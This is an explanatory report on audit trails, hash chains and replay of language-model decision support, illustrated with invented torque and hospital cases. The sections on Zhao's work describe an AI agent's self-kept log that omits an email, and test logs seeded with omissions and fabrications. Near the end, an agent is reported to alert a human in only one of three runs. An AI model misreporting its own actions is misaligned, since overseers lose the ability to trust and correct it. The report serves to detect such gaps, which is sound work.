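# Audit trails and assurance for language-model decision support in maintenance, healthcare and aviation

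## How a retrieval-based assistant produces advice and what can be recorded

A retrieval-based assistant is a program that answers questions from a fixed collection of documents. A search finds the passages that best match the question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Hospitals, aircraft repair stations and aviation bodies use or test such assistants for decision support, meaning the software advises a person who makes the decision and is responsible for it. A pharmacist might ask about a dosing protocol, or a technician about an inspection interval, and get a short recommendation with references to the approved text.

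Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) suits regulated work because the operator can replace a document without retraining the model, and the reader can follow a reference back to the source page. A language model on its own relies on what it learned in training, which becomes outdated when a manual changes, and it cannot reliably cite sources for its answers.

Organisations that rely on such advice want to be able to reconstruct it later, usually from an audit trail. This is a time-ordered record of what a system received, retrieved and produced, which versions were running, and who approved or acted on the result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also requires the trail to be tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected. According to the paper, a trail offers traceability "but not causal explanation". In a RAG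 system, this limit applies mostly to the writing stage. An operator can log each step of the search, but ordinary logs do not explain the model's hidden computation, the numerical operations that produce its words.

### Preparing the documents

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages. If a cut separates the name of a bolt from the number beside it, no later search can rejoin them. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats this cutting as a separate source of error. It tests pieces of 80 to 140 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and checks, for each size, whether the correct answer survived the cutting, before any search takes place.

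In *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) split drone regulations by hand into one passage per article or guidance entry. They left out figures and had a language model rewrite each table as prose. This worked for their regulations, but a maintenance manual may give a torque value only in a table or a drawing. An investigator would then need the original page as well as the stored passage, because the two may not match.

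Next, an embedding model, a smaller neural network, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The drone assistant's model produces 384 numbers per passage. An embedding model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. An index stores each vector with a link to its passage and page.

Anyone with access can inspect nearly all of this. They can read the passages, count them and compare them with the manual. The exception is the embedding. Its 384 numbers have no labels, so an engineer can see that two passages have similar embeddings but cannot say exactly why.

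### Searching and writing

When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector $q$, and the search compares $q$ with the vector $v$ of each passage. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{score}(q, v) = \frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The system keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores and drops the rest, however narrow the margin. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, regard this selection as the main decision in a RAG system because the language model cannot make up for a passage that the search missed. This is slightly too strong as a general rule, since a model has sometimes learned the fact in training, as they acknowledge for questions of general knowledge. However, an answer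 drawn from training is no longer based on the approved text.

Real systems often have more stages. The drone assistant of Immordino and colleagues takes 50 candidates from a vector search, runs a keyword search alongside it, merges the two rankings, keeps ten passages and reorders them with another model. Each stage produces a list of passage identifiers and scores, and a log can include all of these lists or only the last one.

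The program then combines standing instructions, the selected passages and the question into the prompt, the full text that the language model receives. The drone assistant adds passages in order of rank until they fill about 12,000 characters. The system stores the whole prompt as ordinary text.

Writing happens one token at a time. The model computes a number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the program converts these numbers into probabilities:

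$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The model draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is. If two tokens differ by 1 in $z$, the odds between them are about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and about 148 to 1 at 0.2, the setting used in the drone assistant. An operator can log the settings, the finished text and sometimes the probabilities. Some models also generate written reasoning before the answer. Immordino and colleagues keep that reasoning for debugging but do not count it as evidence. This seems right, because the reasoning is also model output.

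The remaining step is the arithmetic that produces each $z_i$. With an openly available model, an operator could in principle record all of it by storing the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and the activations, which are the intermediate results for one particular prompt. An engineer could then check every multiplication. But the record would not show what the calculation was about, because none of its numbers is labelled "torque" or "out of date", for example.

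Researchers also cannot simply read off what each part of a model does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes two obstacles. A neuron can contribute to several features of the computation, depending on context. A large weight can also connect components that never act together in practice, which suggests a function that does not exist. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, notes that interpretation takes laborious specialist work and that researchers have no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful to the computation.

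Some researchers are more hopeful. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that individual neurons have concise descriptions and behave predictably. Their co-author Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, understanding neurons falls well short of explaining why a model recommended a particular torque in one answer, and a repair station could not get that understanding from its logs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding model mechanisms towards work with nearer-term safety uses.

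### An invented example: the wrong torque

In this invented case, a technician asks an assistant for the tightening torque of a hydraulic pump's mounting bolt. The current manual, revision D, gives 38 newton-metres (N·m). Revision D is the approved maintenance data, which the law requires the technician to follow. Revision C, now withdrawn, gave 45 N·m. Someone added revision D to the index without removing revision C.

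The assistant keeps three passages per question. The top three, with scores of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.77, all come from revision C. The correct passage from revision D scores 0.76, ranks fourth and never reaches the model. The assistant recommends 45 N·m, and the technician overtightens the bolt by about 18%. The log entry looks like this:

| Field | Recorded value | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
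| User | Technician 4471 | Whom to interview |
| Time | 14 March 2026, 09:42 | Which revision was in force (D) |
| Query | "Tightening torque, hydraulic pump mounting bolt?" | The technician named no revision |
| Index version | Build 118, 2 March 2026 | Which stored index to examine for old manuals |
| Passages and scores | C-014 (0.82), C-015 (0.79), C-031 (0.77) | All three come from revision C |
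| Prompt template | Torque lookup, version 7 | Whether the instructions mentioned revision dates |
| Model version | Model X, release of 15 January 2026 | Whether the supplier has changed the model since |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, seed 100 | How to set up a rerun |
| Answer | "Tighten to 45 N·m (C-014)." | The figure matches the cited passage |
| Technician's action | Accepted at 09:44; no manual page opened | No sign of a check in the system |

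The entry omits the fourth passage. An investigator with only this record can see that the assistant used an old revision, but not that the right text was in the index and missed the cutoff by a hundredth of a point. To find that out, the investigator needs either a log of the candidates below the cutoff or a preserved copy of build 118 on which to rerun the search. The build number is of little use if someone has since overwritten the build.

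The example is realistic. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) shows that passages from different versions of a document tend to get similar scores, because a version number barely changes the vector. In one case, a question about version 2.0 of a software library brought up the pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5, while the page for 2.0 ranked last of seven. Across four language models, plain RAG correctly answered 34% to 58% of the paper's questions about software documentation and 21% to 26% of those about amended UK statutes. On the software questions, restricting the search to the requested version raised one model's accuracy from 40.5% to 85.5%. A language model wrote the questions, many of them specifically to test version handling, so these figures do not estimate how often a repair station would get a wrong answer. They do suggest that a firm rule about which revision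 the search may use works much better than relying on the right one to score highest.

The torque answer would also have passed a common quality check called faithfulness, which Kim and colleagues describe as the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved passages support. Passage C-014 supports the answer's only statement, so the answer scores 1.0. Faithfulness does not test whether the passage is still in force.

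Off-the-shelf logging would cover only part of the entry. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard field names for software logs. Its *Gen AI* list includes the query, the identifiers and scores of retrieved documents, the model that answered, the temperature, and the seed, which is a number that makes a repeated result more likely but not certain. The list has an identifier for the data source but no field for the index version or for what the user did next. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the prompt and the answer are optional fields with privacy warnings. A repair station that accepted the defaults could therefore have a log of the torque case that omits the torque value.

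### Four questions about the same event

After the bolt incident, people will ask why it happened, and they may mean any of four things.

People who consult an audit trail may want to know who asked a question, which passages the assistant retrieved, what it answered and who accepted the answer. A complete and accurate trail shows this for everything that passed through the system, but it cannot show whether the technician also looked at a paper manual.

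Or they may want to know whether it would happen again. They can find out by replay, which means running the recorded case under stated conditions and comparing the result with the record. With the same index, the same embedding model and a search that checks every passage, the old revision should come first again, though the wording of the answer is less certain to repeat. A quality manager probably cares more about whether advice about other bolts is also out of date, and counting the withdrawn passages in the index is a better way to check that than replaying one question many times.

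It is harder to determine whether the source influenced the answer. Passage C-014 supports the figure of 45 N·m because it contains that figure, but it influenced the answer only if the answer would have been different, or less likely, without the passage. If 45 N·m is a common value for bolts of that size, the model might have produced it from training alone and attached a fitting citation. The log entry would be the same in either case. An experimenter could try to distinguish them by removing the passage, or changing its figure to 51, and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

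The log does not show why the model answered as it did. For example, the model might give no warning even though C-014 carried the heading "Revision C" and the prompt template told it to warn about old revisions. The log would show that both the heading and the instruction were in the prompt, and an experiment might show that the model gives the warning when the heading is larger. Neither would reveal what in the model's hidden computation caused the failure, or which other headings would lead to the same failure.

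### Assurance and the safety case

An operator has to decide whether to use the assistant while some of these questions are still open. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by that evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use in a stated setting.

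A simple assurance case for the torque assistant might claim that the assistant is acceptably safe for helping technicians at one repair station find torque values, provided that they confirm each value in the current manual before using it. The argument is that a technician will apply a wrong value only if the assistant gives one and the technician's check misses it, and that both are rare. The evidence would include a comparison of the index with the list of current manuals, test questions with known answers, and log samples showing that technicians open the manual.

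The incident undermines this safety case in two places. The index held a withdrawn revision, so either the comparison was out of date or nobody made it. The technician also accepted the answer in two minutes without opening the manual in the system. If that is typical, the safeguard the claim depends on is absent. Here the audit trail provides evidence against the safety case, which is arguably the trail's most valuable use.

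The case relies on tests and a human check rather than an explanation of the model's hidden computation, so it depends heavily on how much the tests cover. Kim and colleagues point out that a system can score well on a set of test questions that retrieve only the same 3 passages out of 100. They propose measuring the share of passages that the tests retrieve at least once. In their experiments on clinical and financial documents, choosing questions to raise that share exposed distinct search faults earlier than choosing them at random. For the torque assistant, this measurement would show which parts of the manual no test had retrieved. It would not have caught the bolt error by itself, because retrieving a passage from revision C raises the share just as much as retrieving one from revision D.

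## A proposed tamper-evident record for language models

Anyone investigating the invented torque error would need to know who added revision D to the index without removing revision C, who approved the assistant, and what tests it had passed. A single log entry does not contain all this, and organisations tend to scatter it across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, if they keep it at all. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording it in one audit trail that runs from the choice of a model to its daily use.

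Each entry in the trail records an event, with its time, its type, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. An auditor can use the identifiers to find every entry for one version and read them in order.

| Stage | What the operator records | Examples of event types |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a base model | Exact release, supplier, licence limits, intended and excluded uses, responsible owner | Attestation |
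| Adapting and testing it | Versions of training data, prompts and search indexes; test results and what the tests covered | FineTuneStart, Evaluation |
| Deploying it | What went live, where and when; prompt templates, sampling and search settings; who may change them | DeploymentCompleted, ServingConfigChanged |
| Monitoring it | Repeated checks, signs of changed behaviour, complaints, incidents and repairs | DriftDetected, IncidentOpened |

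A company that trains its own base model would start earlier, with the sources and filtering of the training data.

The record stores human decisions as separate events. An Approval authorises something, such as a wider rollout. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose, and an Attestation is a signed statement, for example that testing is complete. Each names the person who decided, the reason, the scope and any supporting documents. An ordinary technical log might show that version 2 went live in every clinic, but not that the safety committee had approved it for only one clinic. When both facts are in the same sequence, a program can check them against each other. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that rules for high-risk uses could require an Approval before any DeploymentCompleted event.

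The design covers language models in general and gives less detail on retrieval. It treats a search index as a versioned asset, so the trail would show when someone loaded revision D. But none of the paper's event types records which passages a search returned for a given question. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small software library that builds on the design and fills this gap. The library has separate events for a source document, a retrieval, a model's output and a human sign-off, and each event links to the ones it depends on. A reviewer can start from a piece of advice and follow the links back to the source documents.

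### NoteAssist and the delayed follow-ups

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an invented hospital tool, NoteAssist, which drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for primary care. It is a drafting tool with extra training on clinical notes rather than a RAG assistant, but the work is divided similarly. The software proposes a plan, and the clinician checks it and places any orders. The hospital's clinical leaders approve a limited rollout on the understanding that clinicians will review and edit every draft.

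Several months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal laboratory results and scans. In many of these cases the clinician had used NoteAssist. The reviewers want to know whether the tool left out recommendations or encouraged clinicians to rely on standard plans.

With a complete trail, they could see which version each clinic was running on the day of each visit, and whether anyone had changed the prompt template shortly before the delays began. They could also see whether the safeguard for mandatory sections of the note was on, when someone had last tested notes for completeness, and who had extended the tool beyond its early users. If the delays started the week after a new template went live, that would be a good lead.

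It would still be only a lead, since the hospital might have changed its laboratory system in the same week. The reviewers would have to read the patients' charts to find out whether the drafts omitted follow-ups and whether the omissions caused the delays. Ojewale and colleagues say the trail does not replace chart review.

### The software

The architecture has three layers. In the first, small pieces of code called emitters run inside existing tools and record relevant events. The second is an append-only store, which accepts new events but does not allow edits to old ones. The third lets auditors check the integrity of the trail, filter it by identifier, compare two releases and export part of it for an outside body.

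Ojewale and colleagues also published an open-source Python library that implements part of this. One emitter attaches to a training script, and another sits in front of a deployed model and records each request and response, by default as fingerprints rather than text. People enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line tool that prompts for the owner, reason and scope.

The paper describes the overhead as "modest" but gives no measurements, and it reports no trial with real auditors. Nakrani measured the overhead of AuditWeave, which protects its records in the same way. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding it to an unprotected list. That is 93 times as long, but a call to a language model typically takes thousands of times longer than either. Checking a trail of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. The extra computing time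 is therefore a weak reason for leaving a log unprotected, though these figures don't cover storing full prompts and answers for years.

### How a hash chain works

Both libraries protect the trail with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short, fixed-length string. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single character gives an unrelated one. Both libraries use SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that gives the same string. Schneier and Kelsey described chained audit logs in 1999, and *VCT* (2026) applies the idea to chatbot conversations.

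In a chain, the program computes the hash $h_i$ of each entry from its content $e_i$ joined to the hash of the entry before:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(e_i \,\Vert\, h_{i-1})$$

The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues use the fixed word "GENESIS" in its place. Here are three entries that NoteAssist might have produced, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Hash of the entry before | Own hash |
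|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March: Dr Osei approves version 2.1 for one clinic | GENESIS | a3f1 |
| 2 | 9 April: template 5 goes live, follow-up section optional | a3f1 | 77c0 |
| 3 | 20 May: rollout extended to all clinics | 77c0 | e95b |

Suppose someone later changes "optional" to "required" in entry 2. The auditor's program recomputes the entry's hash and gets 1d48, which does not match the stored 77c0. The forger could replace the stored hash with 1d48. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 still lists 77c0 as the hash of its predecessor, so the chain breaks there. Correcting that value changes entry 3's hash, so the forger has to update every later entry too.

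A successful check shows that the entries are in their recorded order and that nobody has altered one without rebuilding everything after it. Nakrani tested this with 2,000 random edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions, and the check detected all of them. As Nakrani says, this result follows from the construction, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works.

The trials did not include a forger who rebuilds the chain. In AuditWeave's largest test, recording took about 39 microseconds per event, which is fast enough to be practical but also means that an operator who controls the file could rebuild 100,000 entries in roughly four seconds.

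Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for software that screens genetic designs, notes that if a chain is valid, any part of it that starts at the first entry is also valid. If the hospital deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still pass. Ojewale and colleagues write that recomputing the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but this claim is too strong for a plain chain like the one in their library.

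The remedy is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the operator cannot change them. On 20 May, for example, the hospital could send "e95b" to a timestamping service, which would sign it together with the date. The hash reveals nothing useful about patients, and a rebuilt or shortened chain would no longer match it. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamps as an optional way to strengthen the record, but in a dispute such timestamps seem necessary. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the integrity check on Amazon's cloud logs relies on trusting Amazon, and so fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute. A hospital facing a claim over a delayed diagnosis has the same problem with its own log. The timestamp protects only entries that existed when the hash was sent, so a hospital that sends one each Friday could still rewrite anything logged since the previous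 Friday.

### What an intact chain leaves open

The check cannot detect an entry that was false when it was recorded. If an engineer recorded the wrong version number on 9 April, the chain would preserve the mistake. Nakrani states that AuditWeave assumes honest recording. The check cannot verify who gave an approval either, because whoever uses the command-line tool types in the name of the decision's owner. Without a personal digital signature, the chain cannot show that Dr Osei made entry 1. It also does not assess the quality of advice, so it would have protected the incorrect recommendation of 45 N·m just as it would the correct one.

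It also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows this with an invented example of an AI agent (software that takes actions itself) that sends emails. The agent's log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. Zhao also proves that two histories, one with a hidden violation and one without, can leave identical logs, so no test of the log alone can distinguish them. Signatures and outside timestamps do not help, because they cover only the entries that the operator submitted.

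There is also some experimental evidence, again about agents. Zhao reports in *Hearsay* (2026) that researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's controlling software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them. Comparing it with a second log detected all 28. A separate process outside the software kept this second log, recording every request to the model and every reply. A program then compared the two, treating entries found only in the outside log as omissions and entries found only in the agent's own log as fabrications or rewrites.

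An assistant that only gives advice should be easier to check in this way than an agent, because it produces fewer kinds of event to match. For NoteAssist, the second record could be the hospital's patient record system. If that system shows 412 drafts in a month and the trail shows 409, three events are missing from the trail. The comparison provides little assurance if the same team can edit both records.

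Zhao notes that if the hospital says a clinician reviewed every draft, one reliably recorded exception refutes the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that every draft was recorded. Zhao recommends specifying the exact claim, the period, the records and who writes them before anyone looks at the results. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor should report that the claim is undecidable and name the record that would have settled it.

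### A clinical framework that promises to log "inference steps"

*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) applies similar ideas to a RAG assistant for clinicians. Alu and Oluwadare describe their framework as purely conceptual and have not built or tested any of it.

Parts of it would improve on the general design. The log would record every update to the medical documents, so an auditor could see which edition of a guideline the assistant had on a given day. Hashes of the log entries would go to a ledger shared among several institutions, so a hospital could not secretly alter its own log as long as the other institutions were independent of it.

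The promise to record "inference steps" is more doubtful. The relevant log field would contain the retrieved sentences that support each claim in the answer, "along with any intermediate reasoning steps". Software can store the sentences, but a sentence can support a claim without having influenced the model's answer. Alu and Oluwadare do not define the reasoning steps. The surrounding program could log its own steps, such as translating "low blood pressure" into the standard term "hypotension", or asking a second model whether a citation fits. The language model can also produce written reasoning, but neither this nor the program's log would record the model's hidden computation.

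In the paper's worked example, a clinician asks about fluids for a patient with suspected sepsis, and the assistant recommends 30 millilitres per kilogram, citing an international guideline. The ledger receives the question, the guideline passage and a hash of the "reasoning chain". An auditor could use the hash to check that a stored copy of the reasoning matches the original, but could not recover the reasoning from the hash.

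Alu and Oluwadare also say that a clinician or regulator could later "replay" the record, meaning read it back rather than run the case again, to see what information the system had and "how it combined those facts". The log could show the information if the hospital still had the patient data behind the hashes, but nothing in the design would show how the model combined it. Ojewale and colleagues make no such claim for their trail.

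### The erased recordings

Sometimes the original evidence is missing. A tool from the medical transcription company Nabla turns a consultation into a transcript and a draft note. It raises the same question about evidence as tools that search documents or give advice, though it does neither. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press article from October 2024, reported that Nabla's tool used a version of Whisper, a speech recognition model that sometimes invents words. Computer scientists had found 187 cases of invented text in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets. In a transcript unrelated to Nabla, Whisper had invented a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

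Nabla estimated that clinicians had used its transcription tool for 7 million visits. It erased the original audio for what its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." If a Nabla transcript had contained an invented medicine, a hash chain could have proved that the transcript was unchanged since the software wrote it, but without the audio, people would have had to rely on memory to determine whether the doctor had mentioned the medicine.

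Two days after the report, Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own model, starting from Whisper, on 7,000 hours of medical conversations to suppress invented text. Its software also split each note into single facts and checked them against the transcript and the patient's details. This can catch errors made in writing the note, but a note that matches a wrong transcript may still pass. Nabla relied on clinicians to notice such errors when they reviewed the note soon after the visit. It said users had never reported invented text as a significant issue, which is some reassurance, though users may not have noticed every case.

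Little has changed since then. Nabla replied in 2024 that it would store audio for individual visits if the clinician opted in, the employer allowed it and the patient consented. According to Nabla's *Trust Center*, the company still did not store audio by default in late 2026. According to its privacy page, the software processes audio in pieces and discards them, and keeps transcripts and notes for 14 days unless the customer chooses another period. Nabla cannot recover a deleted visit, according to its *Storage Policy*. Reviewers who started months after the rollout, as in the NoteAssist example, would find the final notes in the patient record but not the transcripts of the early visits.

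Other suppliers do the opposite. Commure, which sells a similar tool, keeps audio, transcripts and notes for six years. If a clinician deletes a visit, it disappears from the clinician's account but stays in encrypted storage for the rest of the six years.

### Privacy and evidence

Nabla's reasons for deletion are serious. A recording captures far more than a doctor would put in a note. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an observation and interview study, points out that patients mention relatives and friends who never consented to a recording, and that lawyers or complaint investigators could request the material. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* favours preserving patients' own words, but acknowledges the risk of data theft and the legal exposure if a transcript differs from the final note. But a patient harmed by a wrong note would need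 to prove that same difference.

As a compromise, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, propose that the hospital keep the audio under restricted access until the clinician has confirmed the transcript, or for a short fixed period in which staff check a sample, and then delete it permanently. The hospital would keep transcripts without patients' names for later audits. This is a policy argument, and the scheme is untested. Nobody could verify a disputed sentence a year later, but the hospital could measure how often the transcripts are wrong. That error rate is probably more useful for assurance than an archive of unchecked recordings.

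Another option, which Ojewale and colleagues and Alu and Oluwadare both use, is to store hashes instead of text. Deleting an entry from a plain chain breaks the chain, even if the deletion is lawful, but deleting a text stored elsewhere leaves it intact. However, a hash can only confirm a text that someone still has. The NoteAssist reviewers wanted to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits. Identical hashes would show that a clinician changed nothing, but a corrected comma and a rewritten plan both produce a different hash, so the hospital needs the text of the drafts to tell them apart. Hashes of short, predictable data also offer little privacy, because anyone can hash every plausible blood pressure and look for a match.

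The conflict is milder for most of what a RAG assistant handles. Manuals and guidelines contain no patient data, so an operator can keep old index versions and retrieved passages for as long as an investigation might need them, and delete questions that describe a patient sooner. Ojewale and colleagues would also record the retention policy in the trail. An investigator who finds a question missing could then check whether it was due for deletion.

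## Rerunning a recorded case

An investigator who has a complete record of a case, including the prompt, model version and settings, can rerun it but will often get a different answer. This happens even at a temperature of zero, where the program always takes the highest-scoring token and so should give the same answer each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, describes a simple test. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time.

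The 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where they name Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference mattered little. The remaining differences arose in the same way at later tokens. In maintenance advice, the texts could differ in a digit or in whether they include a warning.

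### Why identical requests get different answers

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the remaining 3.4. How much a long sum loses in this way depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme case:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

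In the left-hand sum, 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a much larger number. In another demonstration, the researchers repeatedly shuffled and added up eight numbers whose true total is zero, and got 102 different totals.

To score each token, a language model adds up thousands of products on a graphics processor (GPU), and the order of addition can change the score. The article reports that one large matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave the same result to the last bit every time. It shows that differences between reruns do not usually come from the GPU's parallel cores finishing in a different order, which many engineers had blamed.

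The order of the additions changes because of other users' requests. To save money, servers process several people's requests together in a batch. The routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. A large batch has enough work for each core to add up a whole sum by itself, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split a sum between several cores and combine their results at the end. This changes the order of the additions, and so the last digits of the total.

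The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server. In the invented torque case, the technician asked at 09:42 on a working day, and an investigator who reran the question on a Sunday night would probably share the server with fewer people. The tiny differences in the scores would usually have no effect, but if two tokens were almost tied, their order could switch, and everything the model wrote afterwards would build on a different token. The log entry has no field for other people's traffic, and an operator using a hosted model would have no way to fill one in.

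The remedy is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the researchers improved one kernel.

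### Deterministic serving in 2026

Two open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now include deterministic modes based on this idea. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that these modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system keeps the faster kernels and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, which reduces this to 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. They also found that, with SGLang's standard settings, a change in server load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

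The main obstacle has been lost throughput, and the loss is shrinking. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that one request that needed determinism could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggested this was why people used deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification. By August, *CoRun* (2026) was padding batches to controlled shapes to produce repeatable output with 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels.

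However, a mode labelled deterministic may not always reproduce the same scores. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw token scores from the two deterministic modes under different conditions. Three of the four configurations passed every test on a Llama model, but on Google's Gemma 3 4B all four failed some tests of every type, for example when the server processed a prompt in pieces of a different size. Different scores do not always lead to different words, but an operator who wants exact replay evidently has to test the particular model and setup.

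These modes are for organisations that run a model themselves. Customers of a hosted model can't control how the provider's servers run it. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) measured the results such customers get in a task close to the subject of this report. A model reads the documents for a medical device and drafts an assessment of whether they meet a requirement, with a label, a reason and quoted evidence. An expert then checks the draft and makes the decision.

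Suzuki sent 70 prompts about blood glucose meters to 14 hosted deployments (seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes), five times on each of two days. Every deployment gave different responses to at least one prompt when it was repeated, and 12 of the 14 changed the label on at least one. One prompt concerned a requirement that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run and "Not satisfied" in the next, citing different studies from the same document. In the other three runs that day it answered "Cannot determine".

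Asking for a temperature of zero made little difference, because eight of the deployments rejected the setting and the four Google ones accepted but ignored it. The passages cited as evidence changed more often than the labels. Through Anthropic's own service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. An auditor who compared only the labels would have missed half of these changes. Shorter prompts built from six retrieved passages, much like a RAG assistant's prompts, made only some models more consistent. Nine of the 14 deployments still varied on nearly every prompt.

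Suzuki then built a complete retrieval pipeline on the company's own hardware, with an open model and batch-invariant kernels. It processed 337 documents and wrote 776 assessments. The output of every stage was byte-identical across repeats, interruptions, reorderings and a move to another machine with the same type of GPU. Batch invariance made a test with eight simultaneous users take 18% longer. When Suzuki turned it off in that test, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts, and the label varied on five. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the pipeline, but it is good evidence that a whole RAG system can be replayed exactly.

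It also shows how much the operator has to hold fixed. On a different type of GPU, the same software retrieved different passages or built a different prompt for 126 of the 776 assessments, and 34 labels changed. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) found that common search algorithms can return identical results from run to run, but Suzuki found that rebuilding one widely used type of index from the same vectors changed the results of 3 out of 33 queries. An operator should therefore keep the index itself as well as the documents and instructions for rebuilding it. In the torque case, the correct passage missed the cutoff by 0.01, which is probably far more than rounding could change, so a preserved copy of build 118 should leave it out again.

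### Choosing what to compare

Even a rerun that gives the same answer may have reached it differently. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined this at IBM with AI agents that look things up before they decide. These agents work by calling tools, which are other programs such as a customer lookup. The study analysed 2,957 recorded runs of two synthetic tasks. In one, an agent investigated alerts about suspicious transactions, and in the other, it handled errors in financial data by fixing them, escalating them to a person or quarantining them. The evidence comes from finance, and the agents choose their own steps, so it applies to RAG assistants only by analogy.

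Khatchadourian distinguishes several levels at which two runs can agree. They carry over to the torque assistant roughly as follows:

| Level of comparison | In the finance study | Counterpart for the torque assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Fix, escalate or quarantine | The recommended torque |
| Set of tool names | Which lookups the agent made | Which searches it ran |
| Sequence of tool names | Their order and repetitions | The order and number of searches |
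| Names and arguments | What each lookup asked for | The exact search query |
| Names, arguments and results | What each lookup returned | The passages and their text |

For a given level, the study counts a case as unanimous if all of its runs agree. Write $R_{q1}, \dots, R_{qk}$ for the records of $k$ runs of case $q$, and $\phi$ for the operation that extracts the part to compare. Then

$$U_\phi(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi(R_{q1}) = \dots = \phi(R_{qk}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad U_\phi = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} U_\phi(q)$$

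where $|Q|$ is the number of cases. A score of 84% means that every run agreed on 84% of the cases, which is stricter than 84% of runs agreeing.

Claude Sonnet 4, working on the data errors, repeated its decision in 84% of cases but its sequence of tools in only 26%. In one case, involving a negative trade price, it chose quarantine in all three runs, which would look consistent to someone who saw only the decisions. But it called the tool that alerts a person only in the first run.

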